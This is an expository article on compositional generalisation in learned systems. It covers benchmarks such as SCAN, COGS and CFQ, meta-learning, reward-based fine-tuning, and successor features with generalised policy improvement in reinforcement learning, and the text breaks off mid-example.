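# How learned systems combine shared parts to pursue new goals

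## What it means to combine learned parts for a new goal

Compositional generalisation is the ability of a learned system to carry out a task it never trained on by recombining parts it learned on other tasks. In an example from *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023), an agent learns to push green boxes and jump over red ones. If it has learned pushing and jumping as separate skills that work on boxes of either colour, it can also jump over green boxes and push red ones without further practice. It can't do this if it has learned only two indivisible routines. Most of the systems that researchers test in this way are neural networks, which are webs of simple numerical units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units, called weights, until the network's outputs match the examples.

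A *module* is a part that many tasks share. It may be a matrix of weights in a network, the weight on one kind of reward, a function, a skill such as pushing, or the meaning of a word. The *combination rule* is the fixed procedure that turns a choice of modules into a task, for instance by adding them, taking a maximum or running them in sequence. The *task code* is a list of numbers, one per module, that gives each module's strength in the task. With eight modules, the code (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0) uses the first at full strength, the sixth at half strength and none of the others. A *held-out combination* is a task excluded from training, although each of its modules occurs there in other combinations. Success on held-out combinations is the important evidence that a system can combine modules, because it can get its training tasks right by memory alone.

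Instead of giving the system the code, a person may describe the task in words or show a few examples of it. In Schug and colleagues' experiments, the network receives only demonstrations and has to infer its own code from them.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Choosing one, two or three of 8 modules gives 8 + 28 + 56 = 92 tasks. With the same limit of three, 16 modules give 696 tasks and 32 give 5,488, so each doubling of the modules multiplies the tasks by a little under eight. Raising the limit to six with 32 modules has a much larger effect, giving 1,149,016 tasks. If each chosen module can also be used at any of six strengths, the original 92 tasks become 13,152. Once tasks have more than a few parts, no training programme can cover more than a small fraction of such a family.

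Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks can cope with such families. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that thought is *systematic*: the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others that have the same parts. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, whereas a traveller can learn one line of a phrase book without learning the rest. Their explanation was that the two thoughts have the same constituents in different arrangements. They argued that connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a neural network, had no such explanation, because nothing in a network's design prevents it from having a unit for the first thought and none for the second. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps as the hardware on which a system of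 structured symbols runs. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that they had missed the importance of distributed representations, in which a thought is a pattern of activity across many units and can contain the patterns for its constituents. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, the core claim of such replies was that networks can supply a combinatorial syntax, and processes sensitive to that syntax, without being classical symbol systems. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have classified a network with both features as hardware for a symbol system, so the dispute was partly about terminology.

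The 1988 argument gives good reason to think that a network's design does not guarantee systematic behaviour. It gives much less reason to think that training cannot produce such behaviour, and later research turned to that question. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni reported that a network can reach human-like systematicity when its training optimises it for compositional skill, and they took this as an answer to the 1988 challenge. The remaining problem, which is more tractable, is to find which training tasks and which kinds of system make the right response to a new combination follow from what was learned on old ones.

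### A worked example

Part of that problem arises even in ordinary arithmetic, without a network. Suppose that every task's correct score is the sum of a value for its verb and a value for its object. Push is worth 2, jump 5, green 1 and red 3. The learner receives only scores for whole tasks, not the four values.

| Task | Code (push, jump, green, red) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| push green | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 |
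| jump red | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 8 |
| push red | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 5 |
| jump green | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 6 |

If "push green" and "jump red" are the only training tasks, their scores don't determine the score of "jump green", even though all four words have occurred. A learner that settles on push = 3 and green = 0, with the correct values for jump and red, fits both training scores perfectly and gives "jump green" a 5. A learner with push = −2 and green = 5, and the same values for jump and red, fits them equally well but gives "jump green" a 10. Push can rise by any amount as long as green falls by the same amount, so the training scores are compatible with any score for the held-out task.

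If we add "push red", which scores 5, we can compare push and jump next to the same word. "Jump red" scores 8, so jump is worth 3 more than push. "Jump green" must then also score 3 more than "push green", which scores 3, so its score is 8 + 3 − 5 = 6. The same sum works on the codes in the table. Adding the codes of "jump red" and "push green" and subtracting the code of "push red" gives the code of "jump green".

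The four values are still not fully determined, because raising both verb values by 1 and lowering both colour values by 1 leaves every score unchanged. A learner can therefore combine parts correctly without recovering the experimenter's original parts, as long as its own parts produce the same results when combined.

Larger tables show how much the choice of training tasks matters. Ten verbs and ten objects make 100 combinations but have only 20 values, one of which is free to shift in the way just described, so 19 well-chosen tasks determine all 100 scores. A badly chosen set can be much larger and determine fewer. If the training tasks are every pairing of the first five verbs with the first five objects, and of the other five verbs with the other five objects, they number 50 but leave the remaining 50 scores undetermined. Adding one task that pairs a verb from one group with an object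 from the other determines all of them.

This all assumes that the learner adds the parts. A learner that stored a separate, unrelated entry for each combination would fit the three training scores but have no basis for predicting the fourth. Good training tasks narrow down what the parts could be, but that helps only a learner that adds them.

### What the training tasks have to cover

The example involves two conditions on training tasks. The first, *compositional support*, is that every module occurs in at least one training task. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) notes that a system cannot learn a module that is missing from all its training tasks, and will generally fail on tasks that contain it. "Push green" and "jump red" together meet this condition, but they don't determine how to carry out "jump green".

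Training tasks have *connected support* if a chain of tasks links any one of them to any other, with each task in the chain sharing a module with the next. A training set containing only "push green" and "jump red" fails this condition because the two tasks have no module in common. Adding "push red" links them, since it shares "push" with the first and "red" with the second.

Modules can be linked indirectly, through a long chain of training tasks. Schug and colleagues describe six modules that occur in training in the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6. A network that fits these tasks perfectly cannot be expected to handle the pair 1–6, because no task links the first three modules to the last three. Training on 3–4 as well fixes this, even though that pair includes neither module 1 nor module 6. Without the link, training leaves undetermined the order in which the networks' internal units line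 up across modules, just as it left a shift in a score undetermined in the toy example, and a linking task resolves both. Their theorem about networks whose weights are sums of shared modules requires that every module appear in training and that the training tasks link all the modules, along with some other conditions.

A failure of connected support is a fault in the training tasks, and a cleverer learner does not remove it. Redhardt and colleagues make this point for the same kind of summed-weight task. If the support is disconnected, two different sets of underlying modules can generate exactly the same training tasks while disagreeing on the held-out ones, and then a student of any design may fit the training perfectly and still generalise wrongly. (Their appendix words the link a little loosely: two codes are linked if they agree at any position, which read literally would include two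 tasks that merely leave out the same module. The version of Schug and colleagues, which asks for a shared module that is actually in use, is the one to keep in mind.)

### The formal definition

Redhardt and colleagues also give a general definition of such task families, meant to cover both visual scenes and behaviour. In scenes, the modules are objects and the rule renders a selection of them into a picture. In behaviour, the modules are reward functions and the rule produces the best behaviour for a subset of them. There are M modules, and a task can use at most K of them. A task code is a list of M numbers between 0 and 1, of which at least one and at most K are nonzero. The combination rule turns a code into a task, which is a function from inputs to correct outputs. The result is a *compositional task family* if the rule meets two requirements.

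Distinct codes must give distinct tasks, which ensures that every module in a code affects the result. The push and jump scores meet this condition because 3, 5, 6 and 8 are all different. If jump were worth 4, "push red" and "jump green" would both score 5, and the family would not meet it.

The rule must also have a short description, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) explains as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. For a compositional task family, the length of the shortest program that implements the rule must grow more slowly than exponentially in K, the number of parts that a task may combine. "Add the values" stays short however many values there are. The requirement excludes a list with a separate, arbitrary entry for each combination, because such a list grows as fast as the number of combinations.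 Fodor and Pylyshyn had a linguistic version of the same idea, that a word must make roughly the same contribution to meaning wherever it occurs. Idioms are the exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is not much help with "the man kicked the bucket". If a language consisted entirely of idioms, a learner could not recombine its words to express new meanings.

A model generalises compositionally over a family of tasks if there is a finite set of training tasks that meets two conditions. The number of training tasks must grow more slowly than exponentially in K, and any setting of the model's weights with the lowest possible error on those tasks must also have the lowest possible error on the whole family. This definition limits how many different combinations the model sees in training, but not how many examples it sees of each one.

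The definition requires only that "some" choice of training tasks work, so a bad choice that leads to failure does not count against the model. But it applies to "any" best-fitting setting, so all of them have to generalise. Training on only "push green" and "jump red" doesn't qualify. The true values 2, 5, 1 and 3 are among the best-fitting settings and give "jump green" its 6, but many other settings fit equally well and get it wrong. Read strictly, the definition is rather harsh on large networks. A network with enough capacity to memorise its training tasks will have settings that do so and fail on all other tasks, so its success depends on the training procedure avoiding those settings. Redhardt and colleagues list as an open question under what conditions ordinary training is guaranteed to find the solution that generalises.

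*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) proves that the number of training tasks can grow much more slowly than the family of tasks. Each task is a chain of T steps with D possible subtasks at each step, so there are D^T possible tasks, or 100,000 for ten subtasks and five steps. The number of training tasks needed is only on the order of D, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes a finite set of candidate subtasks and enough data to tell tasks apart. The learner in the proof has the chain structure built in, and it identifies the subtasks in each training task by choosing the ones that make the data most probable. The theorem therefore shows how little training data can suffice in principle, and a network that has to discover the structure for itself may need more.

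### Longer combinations and new parts

A task can be new because it combines familiar parts in a new way or because it has more parts than any task in training, though researchers often speak of generalisation to the unfamiliar as one ability. The doctoral thesis *Systematic generalization in connectionist models* (2023) lists both unseen word combinations and longer inputs as changes on which networks often fail, even though the test data follow the same rules as the training data. SCAN, a set of artificial commands for testing networks, has a separate test for each. Fodor and Pylyshyn also distinguished the two. They called the capacity to understand sentences of any length productivity, and they based their case on systematicity partly because it did not require assuming that human capacities are unbounded.

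*Length generalisation* is success on tasks that combine more parts than any task in training. The toy scores show why this is harder to establish than success on new pairs. Every training task so far has had two parts, and the rules "add the values" and "take twice the average" give the same score on every two-part task, including the held-out ones. On a task with all four parts (push, green, jump and red), the first rule gives 11 and the second gives 5.5. A learner using the wrong rule could score perfectly on every new pair and still fail on the first task with more parts, and further training on pairs would not expose the error.

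New modules are a different case. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that vocabulary does resemble a phrase book, since a speaker can learn what "cat" refers to without knowing what "deciduous conifer" refers to. If blue boxes never occurred in training, no combination rule can determine a value for blue, so failure on "jump blue" wouldn't show whether the learner can combine the parts it has. One example with blue is enough to determine the answer. If "push blue" scores 9 and jump is worth 3 more than push, "jump blue" must score 12.

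## Following new commands made of familiar words

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates short navigation commands into sequences of actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. The modules are the meanings of 13 words, the combination rule is a short list of rewriting steps, and the task code is the command. Every command has exactly one correct translation.

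| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump around left | LTURN JUMP, four times over |
| x twice, x thrice | the actions of x, two or three times |
| x and y | the actions of x, then those of y |
| x after y | the actions of y, then those of x |

"Turn" follows the same patterns but adds no action of its own, so "turn left" is just LTURN. To translate "jump opposite left after walk around left", a learner has to start with the second half, "walk around left", which gives LTURN WALK four times. "Jump opposite left" then adds LTURN LTURN JUMP, for eleven actions in all.

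The grammar's commands can be counted by hand. "Walk", "run", "look" and "jump" can each stand alone or take one of three patterns (plain, opposite, around) in one of two directions, which makes 28 phrases, and "turn" adds six more. Each of these 34 phrases can occur once, twice or thrice, giving 102. A command is either one of these 102 or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so the total is 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910.

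### The original splits

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one at a time. They tried 180 designs, training each one five times, and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. An answer counted as correct only if the entire action sequence was right.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Accuracy of the best design |
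|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random 80% | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | the 16,990 that need up to 22 actions | the 3,920 that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| Add "jump" | "jump" alone, and everything without "jump" | "jump" in combinations | 1.2% |
| Add "turn left" | "turn left" alone, and everything without it | "turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |

The random split is much easier than it looks. Nearly every command is a pair of the 102 phrases, and each phrase appears more than 300 times in a random 80% of the commands. A network can learn the phrases whole and then only has to join two of them. Joining phrases is a kind of combination, but it doesn't show that the network can build "walk around right thrice" out of four words. The split stays easy with much less training data. Accuracy was about 54% after training on 2% of the commands and 93% after 4%. In the 2% version, every test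 phrase without a conjunction had also occurred in training, eight times on average.

In the length split, the best network's few successes were almost all on the shortest test sequences. Networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the output to have the correct length, the best design's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, though it still got only 22.8% of the 48-action commands right. This split measures length in actions, which isn't quite the same as the number of parts. "Jump around left thrice" has only four words but needs 24 actions, while some nine-word commands need few enough actions to be in the training set. So a network can fail on this split without being given a command with more words than those it trained on.

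The "jump" result is the most famous of the four and the hardest to interpret. The training set has compositional support but not connected support, because the only training command containing "jump" shares no word with any other. A learner could fit all the training data with a meaning of "twice" that repeats walking, running and looking but does something else to jumping. People rule this out because they assume that "twice" treats all verbs alike. Lake and Baroni conceded that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. The trained network's internal states were consistent with this. The state for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means that two states point in the same direction. The closest state to the one for "jump" was the one for "run", with a similarity of 0.15.

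"Turn left" was different because its action, LTURN, also appeared during training in the translations of commands such as "walk left". The networks still made odd errors. One translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

Adding commands that combined "jump" with other words to the training data helped, but slowly. Accuracy on the remaining commands was 38.3% with 8 such examples, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. A learner that already had a general rule for "twice" would need only one or two, which suggests that missing evidence was not the whole explanation.

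### Recombining words that are all well known

In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) avoided the problem of the isolated word by using splits in which every word occurs in many training commands, alongside many other words. In one split, the training set contains "walk right", "jump left" and "jump around left", but no verb occurs with "around right". To interpret "jump around right", the network has to combine what it has learned about "around" with what it has learned about the difference between left and right. It got 2.46% of these commands correct. When the training set also included "around right" with the other three verbs, accuracy on "jump around right" was 98.43%.

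So connected support wasn't enough for these networks. They could transfer a pattern from one verb to another, but could not assemble the pattern from "around" and "right". Training on the pattern with a single verb was enough for near-perfect transfer to "jump", although that verb added about 1,100 training commands. When Loula and colleagues added those commands gradually, accuracy reached about 70% with 64 commands and peaked at 512. Length did not explain the failures, because networks trained without any verb followed directly by "right" reached only 23.49% accuracy on such commands, which are among the shortest in SCAN.

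According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a follow-up study found that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together instead of strictly in sequence, generalised better, but their errors still followed no system. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. If so, even a high score would be weak evidence of it.

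### Commands that depend on a scene

In SCAN, a command always has the same translation, regardless of the agent's surroundings. In ordinary language, "the small circle" may refer to a different object in each room. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) therefore places the commands in a grid of coloured shapes. Its benchmark, gSCAN, gives the network a command and a description of the grid, and the correct actions depend on both. Most of the tests share a training set of more than 300,000 demonstrations, and each uses a different combination missing from that set.

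| What is new in the test | Accuracy of the standard network |
|---|---|
| Only the arrangement of the grid (random split) | 97.7% |
| Pushing a heavy square, after training on pulling it | 92.5% |
| Calling a yellow square "yellow" | 55.0% |
| Calling a circle "small" when circles of its size were never called small | 35.0% |
| A red square as the target | 23.5% |
| "While spinning" together with "pull" | 22.7% |
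| More than 15 actions | 2.1% |
| "Cautiously", after one example | 0% |
| A target to the south-west | 0% |

These scores reflect different kinds of failure. When the target was to the south-west, the network's attention (the weight it gives to each grid cell) was on the correct cell, and the agent ended in the correct row or column in 63% of cases. It had located the target but could not combine moving west with moving south. When the network made errors on yellow squares, it hardly ever attended to the target, so it was failing to identify the object. The yellow-square score also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 points over three runs. The 35% on "small" overstates success, because commands that also name the colour leave only two candidates, and the network scored about 53% on those, which is close to chance.

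Ruis and colleagues also tried creating extra training examples by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts, a method that had worked on SCAN. This raised the red-square score to 78.8% but gave no comparable improvement on any other test. Swapping works for colours and shapes, which are fairly interchangeable, but not for verbs and adverbs, which change the actions in different ways.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, later got much better results with a transformer, a general-purpose network in which every element of the input can draw directly on every other. They let the words and the grid cells attend to each other, and the model performed well on most of the splits and beat the more specialised methods. Many of the 2020 failures therefore came from one design, not from neural networks in general. Many of the remaining errors came from the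 language and had little to do with the scene, and the models needed a surprising amount of data for such a narrow set of commands.

### New words and new structures

"Jump twice" puts a new word into a familiar structure, but a sentence can also be new because of its structure. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests the two cases separately. In this test, a network must translate English sentences into logical formulas that state who did what. In the lexical cases, a word appears in a role it never had in training. For example, "hedgehog" is a subject in training, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and an object in the test, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". In the structural cases, two familiar structures combine in a new way. For example, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, and the test uses them as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". Other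 structural cases nest clauses or phrases at least three deep, after training on nesting no more than two deep.

Three network designs, including a transformer, scored 96–99% on new sentences of the kinds in the training set but only 16–35% on the generalisation set. Scores on the three structural cases were at or near zero, so an overall average of 35% across all 21 cases implies about 41% on the 18 lexical ones. Kim and Linzen found that giving the networks 100 examples of each new word instead of one significantly improved scores on the lexical cases, but making the transformer five times larger didn't help. On deeply nested sentences, 90.3% of the errors came from the networks stopping too soon. Length alone doesn't explain these errors, since the networks did considerably better on long sentences with familiar levels of nesting than on more deeply nested ones.

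### Measuring how new a combination is

In SCAN and COGS, a researcher chooses what to leave out of the training data. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) instead defines a measure of how far the test combinations differ from the training ones. The paper applies it to CFQ, a set of 239,357 English questions, mostly about films, for a network to translate into database queries. Rules called "atoms" generate each question, and the ways they fit together are called "compounds". The measure relies on a record of which rules produced each question and how they were combined.

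The aim is to keep the atoms equally common in training and test while making the compounds as different as possible. If p is the share of a compound in training and q its share in the test set, the compound divergence is

D = 1 − Σ p^0.1 q^0.9,

with the sum running over all compounds. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no compound in common. The small exponent on p makes the presence of a compound in training matter much more than its frequency. Suppose that a test set consists of two compounds, A with a share of 10% and B with 90%. If their shares in training are the reverse, D is only 0.15. If B never occurs in training, D rises to 0.87. For atoms the formula uses 0.5 for both exponents, and Keysers and colleagues required that divergence to stay at or below 0.02.

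A search procedure then builds splits with the largest compound divergence it can find, which for CFQ is about 0.7. Three designs scored 97.4–98.5% on a random split but 14.9–18.9% on the maximum-divergence splits, although both kinds had about 96,000 training questions. On SCAN, the same procedure reduced scores from almost 100% to 1.1–6.1%. Across the CFQ splits, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 11–22% for the difference in length between training and test examples. *-CFQ* (2020) notes that accuracy also falls with divergence for designs made specifically for compositional generalisation.

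Kim and Linzen pointed out that a split that maximises this measure may not correspond to any clear linguistic difference. A low score on CFQ shows that a network depends on having seen similar compounds, but it is less helpful than a low score on the "around right" test for identifying which rule the network failed to learn.

### Training on words that keep changing their meaning

In ordinary training, "jump" always means JUMP, so a network can succeed by memorizing what each word does in each context. Lake and Baroni's later method, *meta-learning for compositionality*, makes such memorization useless. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* describes training a network on many short episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. An episode contains study examples, which pair instructions with their correct outputs, and a query, which is an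 instruction without its output.

Suppose the study examples in one episode show that "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue circle, and "dax fep" means three red circles. The correct output for the query "lug fep" is then three blue circles. In the next episode, "fep" may be a colour and "lug" the word that triples. The network, a standard transformer, receives the study examples and the query together as one long input. The training procedure compares its output with the target and adjusts the weights. Because the meanings change between episodes, memorizing what "fep" means doesn't help, so training favours weights that extract the meanings from the study examples and combine them. At test time the weights are frozen, so the network can learn a new language only from the examples in its input.

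To find out how systematic people are, the researchers gave 25 participants 14 study examples in an invented language and then ten queries. The participants' answers followed the rules exactly 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer had to be longer than any in the study examples. Their errors had patterns, with some participants treating every word as the name of one symbol and others keeping the order of the words where the rule required a different one. The network's sampled answers were correct 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% of the time for longer outputs. In the best training run, the network got every query right when it gave its most probable answer.

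The network's training targets included typical human errors, at roughly the rate people make them, which makes its resemblance to people less surprising. A symbolic model with the correct grammar and the same human biases predicted the participants' answers about equally well. The network did better in a freer task, in which 29 other participants guessed the meanings of unknown instructions without examples, but for that task it had trained on other participants' answers. The perfect run is stronger evidence for systematicity, because a network of ordinary design achieved it without built-in symbolic machinery.

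The method also reduced the error on SCAN's "jump" split to below 1%. The researchers made episodes by exchanging the meanings of words in the existing data. When "walk" means JUMP in an episode, JUMP occurs in combinations, so the network can no longer treat it as an isolated action. The exchange supplies the link that the original training set lacked, but it also shows which words are interchangeable. Ruis and colleagues had already raised this difficulty about an earlier version of the approach, because it was unclear what the episodes should exchange in gSCAN, where words refer to objects and manners of moving.

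The benchmark results cover new words and new word combinations, but not the new sentence structures on which models had scored near zero on COGS. *Compositional-ARC* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning that builds on the method, also describes the SCAN and COGS evaluations as lexical. The human experiment included somewhat longer outputs, so the method isn't confined to familiar lengths, but adding a few symbols is a much smaller change than nesting twelve clauses.

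*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reports several examples on which the trained model does not reliably combine what it has learned. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that the method is not meta-learning in the usual sense. Typical methods train a network on each task and also train how it learns, whereas this one has only one level of training, and its final test amounts to one-shot learning. The original paper had already explained that it used the term because every episode is a different task with its own grammar. That is a fair defence of the name, but it doesn't answer the 2025 objection about reliability. A network that had acquired a general rule shouldn't fail on simple variations of its training tasks.

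*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* finds that large language models can also combine new words from examples in the input, without this special training. Learning through weight changes, however, fails on the same kind of task. The paper suggests that predicting the next word over a vast body of text works as a form of meta-learning, because some passages introduce new terms and then use them. This is plausible, but harder to test than the effect of the episodes, because nobody designed the text for this purpose.

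### Pretrained models and a reward for the final output

Pretrained language models have overcome much of the original failure on CFQ. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) further trained two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on each benchmark. With ordinary training, the models averaged 81.1% and 78.7% on CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, where the best network of 2019 had scored 18.9%. On COGS, they scored 81.1% and 82.1%.

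These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. English text often contains "hedgehog" as the object of a verb, so for a model trained on large amounts of it, the benchmark's training set no longer controls which combinations are new. The newer models are also far larger than the networks of 2019 and 2020, and the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training on more text. The newer models are still small by 2026 standards, so their scores don't indicate the limit of what current systems can do.

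Fu and Liu asked whether the form of the training signal matters. Ordinary training scores each token, a word or piece of a word, separately, so an output of 30 actions with one mistake earns nearly full credit even though the translation is wrong. Their method instead scores the whole output. The model produces eight answers to a command, and each receives a reward of 1 if it matches the correct sequence exactly and 0 otherwise. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes answers with positive results more probable. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that command. Training with rewards from the start was unstable for a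 similar reason, so the researchers trained the models in the ordinary way first and then with rewards.

They also tested a composite reward, which gives partial credit for using the right actions and for arranging them in the right pattern.

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary training | Exact-match reward | Composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | Llama | 11.9% | 18.5% | 23.4% |
| SCAN, length | Qwen | 18.4% | 22.7% | 21.8% |
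| SCAN, "turn left" | Llama | 69.0% | 71.5% | 70.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | Qwen | 78.1% | 79.1% | 78.8% |
| COGS | Llama | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.9% |
| COGS | Qwen | 82.1% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | Llama | 81.1% | 83.1% | 83.9% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | Qwen | 78.7% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

Both rewards helped throughout, but most of the gains are only one to three points. The larger gains are on SCAN's length split, where the best score is still close to the 20.8% that a small recurrent network achieved in 2017. The "turn left" scores are lower than the 90.3% from 2017, but Lake and Baroni's version was easier because they repeated the isolated command in training.

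On the length split, Llama with ordinary training answered correctly on its first attempt 11.0% of the time and at least once in ten attempts 23.8% of the time. With the composite reward, the figures were 23.9% and 24.4%. The reward made the model much more likely to give a correct answer first, but hardly increased the number of commands it could solve within ten attempts. Fu and Liu found the same pattern on the CFQ split they examined. They also found that the wrong answers of models with ordinary training contained more fragments common in the training data, which suggests that the reward works partly by making models less likely to repeat familiar sequences.

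On the long commands, the remaining errors were often small. With the composite reward, Llama's outputs included 98% of the required kinds of action and matched the correct pattern at 92% of positions, but only 23% of the outputs were entirely correct. Accuracy fell further for outputs of more than 26 actions with every training method.

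## Goals that are weighted sums of rewards

Each SCAN command has one correct sequence of actions, and the training data contain many examples. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent instead receives a numerical reward after each move and learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many goals are weighted sums of a few kinds of reward, such as coffee and food. The kinds of reward are the modules, the weights are the task code, and the combination rule is addition. An agent that has practised fetching coffee and fetching food might face the new goal of fetching coffee while avoiding food, which has the code (1, −1).

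When a new goal is a sum of rewards, finding good behaviour for it is harder than adding up the rewards, because the best behaviour for the sum is usually not a mixture of the best behaviours for its parts. For example, a shopper who wants both bread and cheese may do best at a shop that is second-best for each, rather than at the shop with the best bread or the one with the best cheese.

### Successor features

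At each step the agent is in a state, such as a position on a map, and takes an action, which leads to a reward and a new state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if the agent earns it on its next move, 9 on the second move, and 8.1 on the third. The *action value* Q^π(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on.

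An action value is a single number that depends on both the environment and the goal. If coffee becomes more important than food, the old number is wrong and contains nothing that would help to correct it. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by keeping the two influences apart. They assume that the reward for a move is

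r = φ · w,

where φ is a list of features of the move (for example, 1 if the agent has just picked up coffee and 0 otherwise) and w is the list of weights. The dot means that we multiply matching entries and add the results. If φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the feature lists of the first, second and third moves, the action value is

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γ φ₂ · w + γ² φ₃ · w + …] = E[φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + …] · w = ψ^π(s, a) · w,

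where E stands for the expected value. The weights are the same at every step, so we can take them out of the sum. What remains, ψ^π(s, a), is a list of *successor features*. Each entry is the discounted amount of one feature that the agent can expect under policy π. A new goal changes w and leaves ψ alone, so the agent can work out how good an old policy is for the new goal with a few multiplications.

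Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, illustrate this with a commute. One route to the office has length 4 and passes a café with three-star coffee and five-star food. On a day when distance matters 50% more than coffee and food doesn't matter, the route is worth −1.5 × 4 + 1 × 3 = −3. On a day when the agent is hungry and food matters as much as coffee, it can use the same three numbers to compute the route's new value, −6 + 3 + 5 = 2, without walking the route again.

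Learning successor features takes no new kind of algorithm. They satisfy the same recursive equation as ordinary action values, with the features in place of the reward:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γ ψ^π(s′, π(s′))],

where s′ is the next state. An agent can therefore learn each entry as if that feature were a reward of its own. It can find the weights for a new goal by fitting a straight-line formula to the rewards it observes, which is a much simpler problem than learning to act. The idea extends Peter Dayan's successor representation of 1993, which predicts how often an agent will visit each individual state. Features allow the same trick in environments with too many states to list.

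An agent can also learn about a feature that had a weight of zero in every training task, because it predicts all the features under every policy. Compositional support is therefore easier to achieve here than in SCAN. But the agent still needs experience of the feature, and may get little if it never seeks the feature out.

### Choosing actions with stored policies

The simplest way to use these evaluations is to pick the stored policy with the highest value for the new goal and follow it throughout. Barreto and colleagues' second idea, *generalised policy improvement*, makes a fresh choice at every state. For each available action and each stored policy, the agent calculates the value of taking that action once and then following that policy. It takes the action with the highest value:

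π(s) = argmax over a of [max over i of Q^(π_i)(s, a)].

At the next state, the agent repeats the calculation and may choose a different stored policy. Suppose the commuter knows a direct route through café A, another through café B, and a third that goes through a park to café A, on to café B and then to the office. With weights of −1.5 for distance and 1 each for coffee and food, the agent first takes the direct road to café A. From there, the rest of the third route is now the best continuation, so the agent goes on to café B. None of the stored policies follows this whole route.

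If the stored action values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well from every state as the best stored policy does from that state. Suppose policy 1 is the best from the agent's current state. The agent picks the action and stored policy with the highest value, so taking that action and then following that policy is at least as good as following policy 1. The same argument applies at every later state, so switching never lowers the return, and it raises the return when different policies are best in different states. If the values are off by as much as ε, the combined policy may do worse than the best stored policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall can be as large as 2.

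That theorem compares the new policy only with the old ones, which may all be poor for the new goal. Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the combined policy can fall short of the best possible policy, provided that each stored policy is optimal for its own goal. The shortfall is at most

2(φ_max × d + ε) / (1 − γ),

where d is the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has stored a policy, and φ_max is the length of the longest feature list. The bound is small when the agent has already learned a similar goal and estimates its values accurately. It gets larger as γ approaches 1 and the distant future counts for more.

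### A place that neither policy visits

An invented example shows how the combined policy can miss a much better option. From the start, an agent can reach place A, place B or a junction in one move. From the junction, it can reach A, B or a third place, C, in one more move. A gives a reward of (5, 0), meaning five units of the first kind of reward and none of the second. B gives (0, 5), C gives (4, 4), and the junction gives nothing. The episode ends at A, B or C, and the discount is 0.9.

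A policy trained for the weights (1, 0) goes straight to A for a value of 5. Reaching C would be worth only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Even at the junction this policy chooses A, because 5 is more than 4. By the same reasoning, a policy trained for (0, 1) always goes to B. For the new goal (1, 1), the agent calculates these values at the start:

| First move | Then follow the A policy | Then follow the B policy |
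|---|---|---|
| To A | 5 | 5 |
| To B | 5 | 5 |
| To the junction | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |

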